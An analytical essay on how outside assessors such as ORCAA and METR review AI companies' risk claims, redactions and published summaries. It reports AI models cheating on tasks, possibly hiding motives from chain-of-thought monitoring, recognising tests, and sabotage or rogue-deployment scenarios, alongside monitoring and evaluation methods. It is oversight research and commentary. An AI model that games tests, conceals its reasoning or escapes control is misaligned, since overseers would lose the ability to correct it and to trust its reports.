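Careful wording still can't stop a company from altering a quotation, as HireVue did, or a journalist from summarising the report loosely, so readers need to be able to check the original. HireVue made ORCAA's report available, but readers had to accept a legal agreement before they could see the disclaimer. The assessor also needs to be free and willing to correct the company in public. ORCAA's notice on the day of the announcement, Appel's *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (2021), only directed readers to an article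 in Wired and to HireVue's download page. Rules on how companies may summarise an assessment would also help, and several proposed standards now include them.

Both kinds of assessment have since changed. New York City's Local Law 144 now requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, so auditors have a more definite question to answer. Employers must show that an audit took place, but some software companies arrange the audits themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*. HireVue hired another firm, DCI Consulting Group, to check its algorithms for bias by race, gender and the two combined, following the city's proposed rules (HireVue, 2023).

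The newer reports can also be easier to interpret. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for the hiring-software company Harver names the product and the law on its cover, and has separate headings for the auditor's opinion, the scope and what was out of scope. A company could still quote the opinion alone, but a reader who opens the document can quickly find what the auditor left out.

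Assessors of the most advanced models now publish more of their work themselves. The public first learned of ARC's work on GPT-4 from OpenAI, which chose what to report. METR published its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports under its own name, although Anthropic had a veto over the October review.

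## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk between October 2025 and November 2026, according to the list in METR's *Updates*. METR never concluded that the risk was high. In 2025 it agreed with Anthropic because it thought Anthropic's own evidence was good enough, but by May 2026 it agreed only because of evidence from elsewhere.

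### How METR builds a review

The reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026 share a format. METR first gives a synopsis of Anthropic's case and lists the public and private evidence it saw. It then picks out the main claims and judges each in three ways:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or left gaps it could easily have filled.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic was as confident as the evidence allowed.
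- **Agreement:** whether METR believes the claim, using evidence from Anthropic's report or from anywhere else.

METR judges the argument for a claim separately from the claim itself, so it can call a claim badly argued and still believe it. It then makes recommendations, and an appendix describes what Anthropic shared and when, and how much control Anthropic had over publication.

METR also grades each problem it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the key conclusion. A critical issue would make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. None of the three reviews contains a critical issue.

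In its 2025 tables, METR labelled problems that didn't affect the conclusion "non-critical". In 2026 it changed the label to "significant issue(s)" but kept almost the same definition, so someone comparing the tables might think Anthropic's work had deteriorated more than it had. "Significant" is an awkward name for such problems, and the IAASB warns practitioners against using the word in agreed-upon procedures reports.

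### Four criteria for redactions

Anthropic removes some passages from its risk reports before publishing them. It gave METR both versions of the first report and asked METR to comment publicly on the removals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applies four criteria to them. Scope is what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much. Justification is whether METR agrees with the reasons Anthropic gave in public. The balancing test is whether Anthropic reasonably weighed its legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. Materiality is whether anything removed matters to METR's disagreements with the report.

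A justified redaction can still affect a reviewer's assessment. Anthropic redacted its estimate of how much more "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) was used to train Claude Opus 4 than an earlier model. METR agreed with this redaction because competitors could plausibly benefit from such details. But the estimate and details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1 were the only redacted material that affected METR's assessment. METR asked for a summary, and Anthropic's published report then disclosed that METR had seen an estimate.

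In the March 2026 review, METR accepted all five redactions but corrected some of the labels. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as intellectual property, and METR found that one of those contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

These criteria cover only text that a company has redacted from its report, but a company can also keep a fact from the public by leaving it out of the report entirely. In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed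 faults. Readers know about this only because METR included it in the review. In May 2026, METR had no redactions to judge, but Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have published it.

### The pilot review, October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, including a model poisoning its successors' training data or escaping the company's control. METR agreed with the conclusion and found the evidence for the most important parts of the argument rigorous enough to support it.

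METR's main disagreement with Anthropic is close to a hardest judgement call, though METR doesn't call it one. Anthropic relied partly on reading Opus 4's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad motive might not be complex. A model might do it "instinctually" and never write anything incriminating, especially if training had penalised it for writing such things. METR still considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

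The appendix describes how METR learned about the training. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model against writing about deception or other misbehaviour. Anthropic at first indicated that the pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

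A reader who saw only the verdict would not know that one of Anthropic's answers had changed under questioning. METR also had permission to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistency between that employee's account and Anthropic's answers. METR published the checklist but was not able to publish the answers.

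### Claude Opus 4.6 and sabotage, March 2026

Anthropic made the same claim about Claude Opus 4.6, that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed again. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) grades 15 claims. METR agreed with ten and mostly agreed with four. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

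The difficulty was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic argued that it had largely dealt with this by generating new scenarios for each run. METR expected models to recognise even new scenarios as artificial. In that case, researchers could learn little from good behaviour in them unless they also measured how often the model noticed and how its behaviour changed when it did. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more. In its own measurements, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way for both models.

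METR could accept the conclusion despite its uncertainty about this claim because the argument had other support. It agreed that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals and that the model would struggle to carry out an ambitious plan under monitoring. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise.

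METR's second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to catch dangerous new abilities.

Summaries can easily oversimplify this mixture. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis* was written by a language model and is useful here only as an example. The headline is roughly right, but it changes "very low but not negligible" to "low", which is a worse grade on Anthropic's scale. "Urges deeper analysis" also makes METR's doubts about the existing evidence sound like advice for next time.

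Someone who started from METR's tables could make the opposite mistake and write a headline about major safety issues at Anthropic. Almost all the words would be METR's, since METR labelled seven of the 15 claims "significant issue(s)" and wrote of two major disagreements. The headline would be wrong because METR's ratings concerned the strength of Anthropic's argument, and by METR's definition none of the issues affected the key conclusion.

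### The staff survey behind the May 2026 review

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate AI research, and AI research would serve as an early proxy for other fields. Opus 4.6 already scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the model fell short, and relied mainly on the staff survey instead.

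The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

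METR also doubted that employees could answer the question well. Its randomised trials on how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of what AI does for their work. It thought the wording might also push answers downwards, because employees read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to rule a capability threshold in or out, and the key question appeared under a label about abilities "we don't expect to see".

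Even so, three of the 16 participants at first thought such a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, but not the 11 who had answered "unlikely", and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but noted that people might feel more pressure to play down a risk in conversation than in a survey.

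One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person among those who said no, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". According to METR, Anthropic should have reported that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered. The correction barely changes the total. The larger concern is that nearly a third of the participants had originally given a worrying answer and Anthropic had rechecked only those answers.

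Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic had not explained why AI research would be automated before, for example, research on biological weapons. METR thought this was probably true but lacked the expertise to investigate it. Second, ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

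### An unsupported claim is not a false one

The table paraphrases the three central claims and METR's judgement of each.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

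METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. It accepted the first claim and the last but wasn't sure that the last followed from the first.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model can automate a key field of research. A survey this blunt might have an 80% chance of giving a reassuring result if the model had the ability, and a 95% chance if it didn't. A reassuring result should then lower the reader's estimate only to about 17%. The result is very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, but it gives no reason to think the model has it.

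Now suppose months of public use pass without any credible report of such automation. If the chance of seeing no reports were 5% with a capable model and 100% with an incapable one, the estimated probability that the model is capable would fall from 17% to about 1%. The conclusion would then be well supported, but almost none of that support would come from the survey.

METR's hardest judgement was how much to infer from that silence and its own tests of the model. A company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it. If the chance of a company staying silent about a capable model were 30% instead of 5%, the reader's estimate would be about 6%, which many people would not call very low.

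Without the outside evidence, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, but disagreeing is a weaker claim than saying the risk was high. Someone can reject "very low" because they think the risk is low or moderate, or because they don't think anyone can tell.

METR relied on evidence that appeared after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, so its agreement in May does not show that Anthropic had good enough grounds in February. A record of public use also could not reassure anyone about a model that only the company's own staff can use. METR's review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced in April.

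The outside evidence affected how METR graded the flaws. An issue is critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the conclusion, so a very weak argument can't receive the worst grade if METR accepts its conclusion on other grounds. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers were inadequate. A reader who takes "significant" as a measure of Anthropic's reasoning will think the reasoning was better than METR thought it was. Grading the argument separately from the conclusion would avoid this.

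### Why some reviews have two versions

METR published two versions each of its March and May reviews. The first March version covers the report Anthropic sent on 11 February, and the second covers the report as Anthropic had revised it by 3 March, after seeing METR's draft. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from the second version. The original May version covers Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and the update covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. Both times METR recommended the earlier version to readers, explaining in March that it covers the report as METR originally received it (METR, 2026).

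In the summary of the original May review, METR calls the miscounted answer a significant issue. In the summary of the update, METR says it has no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and the miscount appears only in a footnote and an appendix. People normally assume that the latest version of a document is the best one, and those who read only the update's summary would miss the error.

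The 2025 review has only one version. According to a footnote, an earlier draft contained six significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with three and nine in the version METR published. The totals give some idea of how much changed, but readers can't see what most of the original problems were.

Letting a company revise its report gives the public a more accurate one. Auditors also have companies correct errors in their accounts before publishing them. But the issues listed in a final review are those left after the assessor has helped improve the report. A careless developer that accepts every correction could end up with as short a list as a careful one, and only the earlier version of the report would show the difference.

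Some faults are also easier to fix by revision than others. Anthropic could correct the count of survey answers in a sentence, but making the survey more informative would have required running a better one, so METR's main criticism is the same in both May versions.

The exchanges changed METR's judgements too, sometimes for reasons it could not share. Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR at first objected that Anthropic had not analysed why. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately, but readers are not told what it was.

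Anthropic could also have vetoed either 2026 review but didn't. The only redaction was in March, when METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if one was never published. Anthropic has since given up the right to block METR's publications, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

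### The reviews of the August 2026 report

By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. METR had raised this doubt in both of its sabotage reviews.

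Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section in October. Mowshowitz's heading suggests they had much the same mix of doubt and agreement as in March, but this time they had only Anthropic's report to work from. METR had learned about the training pressure in 2025 and the missing survey answer in 2026 by questioning Anthropic. Reading a report closely can expose a weak inference, but it probably would not have revealed either of these facts.

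METR had much more access for the November review and disagreed with Anthropic more directly. Anthropic's threshold for concern was AI progress moving twice as fast as it did before AI began to speed it up. In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before. METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it.

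In May, METR believed a claim that Anthropic had failed to support. In November, it had reason to doubt the claim itself, though by writing "plausible" it stopped short of calling the claim false. METR could still agree that the risk of catastrophe was low, because the threshold is an early warning that a company should cross before the danger becomes acute. The disagreement also concerned the gap METR had pointed out in May, since AI can double the pace of research long before it fully automates research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's companion report on the pace of research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

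## METR's 2026 risk assessment of four AI companies

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR judged the company's arguments. For the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR made its own assessment of one kind of risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the companies could veto the result. In a footnote to the executive summary, METR described how its need to stay on good terms with them had affected the work. Assessors rarely disclose such judgement calls, which concern their own conduct more than the evidence.

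### From private reports to a public one

METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and provided non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.

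METR collected information from the companies with a questionnaire. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who ran the process at METR, writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although such an open question might have revealed problems nobody at METR had thought of. Company lawyers and communications staff looked at the answers before METR received them.

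As further evidence, METR ran its own tests, set the models eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's infrastructure), and studied incidents that companies had reported publicly or privately. For Anthropic, it could also draw on a separate exercise in which a METR researcher had worked inside the company.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy, and it made minor edits after they commented. METR said in the launch posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* that the companies had "no editorial control". They didn't control the wording or the conclusions, but a company may still be able to keep the best evidence for a conclusion out of the public report by refusing to let METR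 disclose it.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", but not the means to make them highly robust. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

### What the redaction summary statement covers

The companies redacted some facts, but METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted otherwise, no further redacted information from any of them was "important to our conclusions".

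METR explicitly mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It would mention such a redaction in a "qualified" statement or in a note elsewhere in the report. The published statement allows for such notes, so readers have to search the report to find out whether there are any.

Auditors also use the word "qualified" and the idea of a stated exception, but for a different problem. When they qualify an opinion because evidence is missing, they haven't seen the evidence themselves, so their conclusion is less certain. METR has seen the redacted information, so a qualified redaction statement would warn readers that they can't fully check a conclusion, even if METR is sure of it. An unqualified statement wouldn't be a favorable judgement of a company, since METR could attach one to a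 report that found extreme danger.

METR also uses a different threshold from auditors, who ask whether something would matter to a reasonable investor. METR asks whether it mattered to METR's own conclusions. Suppose an assessor knows of ten incidents that support a claim, and the companies let it publish three. If those three would have been enough to convince the assessor, none of the other seven was important to its conclusion. But a sceptical reader might need to see all ten to be persuaded. Something similar happened here on a smaller scale. METR disclosed that companies had removed "interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims, but it did not consider these important enough to qualify the statement.

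The statement also can't cover facts METR never received. For example, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for its supporters, says METR was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. That conclusion rests partly on an absence of reports, and if a company had not told METR about such an incident, METR would have had nothing to redact.

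METR's later statements are more informative. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues added that none of their conclusions had changed during Anthropic's review of the text. In November, METR specified that it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

### Leaving the pilot silently

Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without the public finding out. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships influenced the decision to offer this option.

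Readers can infer that the four named companies stayed. Nothing in METR's summary suggests that a fifth company took part and left, but readers can't rule it out. They also can't tell whether the four would have stayed if their private reports had been worse.

Suppose eight companies join a pilot on these terms, and the assessor privately finds a high risk at four of them and a low risk at the other four. Three of the high-risk companies read their private reports and leave, and one low-risk company leaves for an unrelated reason. The public report then covers one high-risk company and three low-risk ones. Even if every sentence in it is true, readers will think that a quarter of the companies have a high risk, when the assessor found a high risk at half.

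It would help readers if the assessor could at least publish the number of departures. They would then know that four companies were missing and that anywhere from one to five of the eight had a high risk. This range is too wide to be a very useful estimate, but it would stop readers from relying on the figure of a quarter. But so few companies build the most advanced models that outsiders might guess which ones had left.

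Companies can also avoid a bad result by refusing to take part, and some of the four might have refused without the silent exit. But a company that refuses at the start has to guess what the assessor will find, while under METR's terms it could read its private report before deciding. KPMG avoided this problem by setting an early deadline for companies that wanted published findings.

The option to leave can affect a report even if no company uses it, because an assessor who wants to keep all four participants has a reason to be accommodating. METR doesn't report that any company threatened to leave. The selection problem also means that readers shouldn't assume METR's findings are typical of other developers. Apart from the pressure to be accommodating, it doesn't weaken the findings about the four companies.

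### Redactions, unflattering claims and comparisons

METR also disclosed that it had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, so some facts were probably left out of the report even though METR saw no strong reason to hide them. Readers can't tell how many there were or which companies removed them. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, by contrast, METR had told readers what it thought of all five redactions.

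In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. Readers can infer that METR considered more criticism than it published, but not that the criticism was correct. Most careful authors would drop such a claim. But readers can't tell from the footnote whether METR also dropped flattering claims of the same quality. If an assessor removes ten weak criticisms and keeps ten weak compliments, the report will be too kind, even though each omission was reasonable.

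METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, so the lack of a ranking isn't evidence that the four were equally safe. Not ranking them may be sensible, because a ranking could penalize a company for its openness. METR had worked inside Anthropic, and assessors will usually find more problems at a company that lets them look more closely.

Readers may compare the companies anyway. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* described one incident involving an OpenAI model and another involving an Anthropic model, but named none from Google or Meta. The companies were allowed to have their information anonymised, so a company's absence from the examples might show only that it was more guarded about what it disclosed, but a reader could easily conclude that Google's and Meta's models behaved better.

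### Can METR show that the omissions didn't matter?

METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite all this, and it has a reasonable case. Earlier arrangements required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for the companies' approval, but this one did not. METR tested the models itself, so it didn't depend only on what the companies told it. It also volunteered the information that critics now use against it, which an assessor mainly trying to please the companies would have had little reason to do.

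A reader who commented below the summary was less reassured, writing, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR can tell the public that nothing it withheld would have changed its conclusions, but it can't prove this without publishing what it withheld. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of what mattered, and its relationship with the companies may have influenced that judgement without anyone at METR noticing.

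Social ties, as well as money, could give AI companies influence over METR. According to Mother Jones, METR disclosed in May that some members of its team were socially close to people who work for AI developers. A METR staff member told the magazine that it was extremely important to minimise pressure from professional, material or social connections, and that METR therefore takes no money from the companies and tries to be open about the terms of its work. METR still depends on the companies for access, however, which could also put pressure on it.

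Secrecy may also have made the analysis worse. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Cotra recalled that "a whole host of new considerations" came up once the redactions were settled and the group could talk to more of its peers. Few people had therefore been able to challenge METR's judgement that a redacted fact was unimportant.

By September, Cotra was arguing in a personal capacity for much fuller disclosure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that outsiders should be able to form their own views on hard scientific questions without trusting the evaluator's judgement calls. She also argued that publishing the evidence would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. She accepted that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie outright, and that companies' trade secrets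 would rule out perfect transparency.

Checking the omissions in private might help when they can't be published. American auditors have to record why they left out a possible critical audit matter, and inspectors can read that record. A second AI assessor with the same access could read the passages METR left out and report whether it agreed that they were unimportant. The second assessor would also need the companies' permission, though, so it might be no more independent than METR.

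METR does not explain in the footnote what it would have done if the findings had been much worse. A company could have read an alarming private report and withdrawn, leaving METR with no approved facts from that company to publish. METR might still have issued a general warning based on public evidence. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote in a statement quoted in *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) that developers were probably on track to build AI capable of causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, quite possibly within a few years. Her statement shows that METR's leadership is willing to alarm the public, but it is weaker evidence that METR would publish an equally alarming finding about a named company, because she criticised AI developers in general and put no particular relationship at risk.

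### What the report left out, and what the press left out

METR's launch posts described the subject of the report as AI agents "intentionally causing harm within an AI company". This excludes criminals who misuse a model, thieves who steal one, and agents that do damage by mistake, so the report covers only part of the third route to harm. In her statement, Barnes also doubted that security was good enough to stop adversaries from stealing dangerous models, a danger that METR's conclusion that rogue deployments could not be highly robust does not address.

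The finding also applied to a particular month. The assessment window closed about two months before METR published the report, and METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the months following publication.

Futurism reported some of these limits by quoting METR's conclusion at length, including the dates, the word "pilot" and the kinds of company response that a rogue deployment could not have withstood. METR had written these limits into the finding, which ORCAA had failed to do with HireVue. The article did not mention that misuse and theft were outside the scope, that companies could have left silently, or that they had removed information. It also told readers that the researchers saw no reason for alarm "just yet". METR's summary contains no such reassurance, and Haggstrom called the same report "alarming and important".

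Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gave the assessment one sentence, which described METR as studying risks "including" the deployment of agents in ways their developers did not intend. The word "including" makes the assessment's scope sound wider than it was. The sentence also obscures the main idea, which is that the agents start the deployment themselves in the scenario METR assessed.

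Two articles are a small sample, but METR's own summary for supporters has similar gaps. METR called the report the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development, without adding that it covered only one kind of risk. METR also wrote that it could bound the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". It probably meant caveats about access and technical evidence, which had improved. But supporters who read only this summary would not learn about the silent exit or the omitted claims. METR could have made the silent exit harder to omit from summaries by writing in its main conclusion that the finding applied to "the four companies that chose to remain in the pilot".

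## METR's assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

In its May 2026 report on four companies, METR said that, apart from any exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Six months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opened with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR still published its view that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the change.

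### Eleven weeks of access

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow progress. These questions matter because AI systems that help build better AI systems could make dangerous abilities appear suddenly. METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

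Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, and data on how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved. METR also saw staff numbers, the amount of code written, and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. It read internal surveys and interviewed about 15 key staff. METR then sent Anthropic a private report of about 100 pages, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, and Anthropic decided what to remove from the public version.

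The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some analysis and gave feedback. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably improved the assessment, but it also gave Anthropic staff some influence over how METR understood the data.

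METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also disclosed that, midway through, Anthropic had dropped a planned check on how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. The missing check doesn't weaken the estimates of acceleration, but it leaves the assessment with no finding, favourable or unfavourable, on whether Anthropic devotes enough computing power to safety.

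### What METR found

| What METR estimated | Central estimate | How uncertain METR was |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Share of the acceleration in October 2026 due to AI | About 80% | Substantially uncertain |
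| Bottlenecks in the next 12 months | No evidence of significant ones | Not confident, because its understanding had changed several times |

The benchmark figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. As a hypothetical example, if scores rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points in the following year, growth would be 1.9 times as fast.

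The confidence interval accounts for errors in each model's score but not for other choices in the analysis. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty varies across the tasks, most of which fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

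METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier growth might have been unusually slow. If a normal year in the invented example brought 13 points, the latest gain of 19 points would be only about 1.5 times the normal gain. The index might also exaggerate progress because it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. But the estimate could be too low if further automation of research is already speeding up progress again.

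Outsiders could not have calculated METR's figure of 1.9 from public models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5, and that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR's broader estimate of "around twice" is even harder for the public to check, because it also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR would have been surprised by a value outside the range of 1.3 to 3, but this range is not a statistical interval.

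### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Deciding how much of the acceleration was due to AI was probably METR's hardest judgement, though METR did not say which was hardest. METR had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have improved its models without AI, which nobody could observe. By contrast, anyone with the scores can calculate a growth rate, even if they disagree about the method.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Other explanations were harder to exclude. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share of the acceleration. METR concluded that other factors had probably played a large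 role in late 2025 and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, so its estimate also depends on how quickly AI's role grew during the year.

In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The staff had voted with emoji reactions, and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. If half the time in a research project originally went on tasks that AI makes 12 times faster and half on waiting for training runs, the whole project would go only about 1.85 times as fast.

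In July, Thomas Kwa of METR had tried another approach, applying standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was of the same quality and no wordier than before, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. According to a note at the top, the assumptions and conclusion are Kwa's opinion, and others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, model improvement need not speed up by the same factor as researchers' output.

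Readers who combine "twice as fast" with "mostly due to AI" could also easily misread the 80% estimate as meaning that AI alone doubled the pace, which doesn't follow from METR's central estimates. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI's added contribution. AI therefore made progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If AI caused only half the increase, it made progress about 1.33 times as fast.

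METR disclosed a disagreement within its team about the overall pace, though not specifically about AI's share. Even after seeing the internal evidence, only "most" of the staff on the project believed that the pace had about doubled, according to the German translation of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. "Most" could mean anything from a bare majority to everyone but one person, and the others could have favoured a lower or higher figure. Publishing each person's estimate would be more informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates, so METR may not have been free to do so.

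### A conclusion without its best evidence

The notice at the top of METR's report refers readers to a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. METR wrote that the table, or notes elsewhere in the report, covered every redaction important to its conclusions. It added that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

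A table like this is more useful than a general warning because readers can adjust their trust in each conclusion separately. They can examine the published benchmark estimates and their alternatives. They have much less basis for judging the conclusion about bottlenecks, because Anthropic removed most of the detail and METR's view had changed several times.

METR had seen the redacted evidence, but wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty about what it saw. METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

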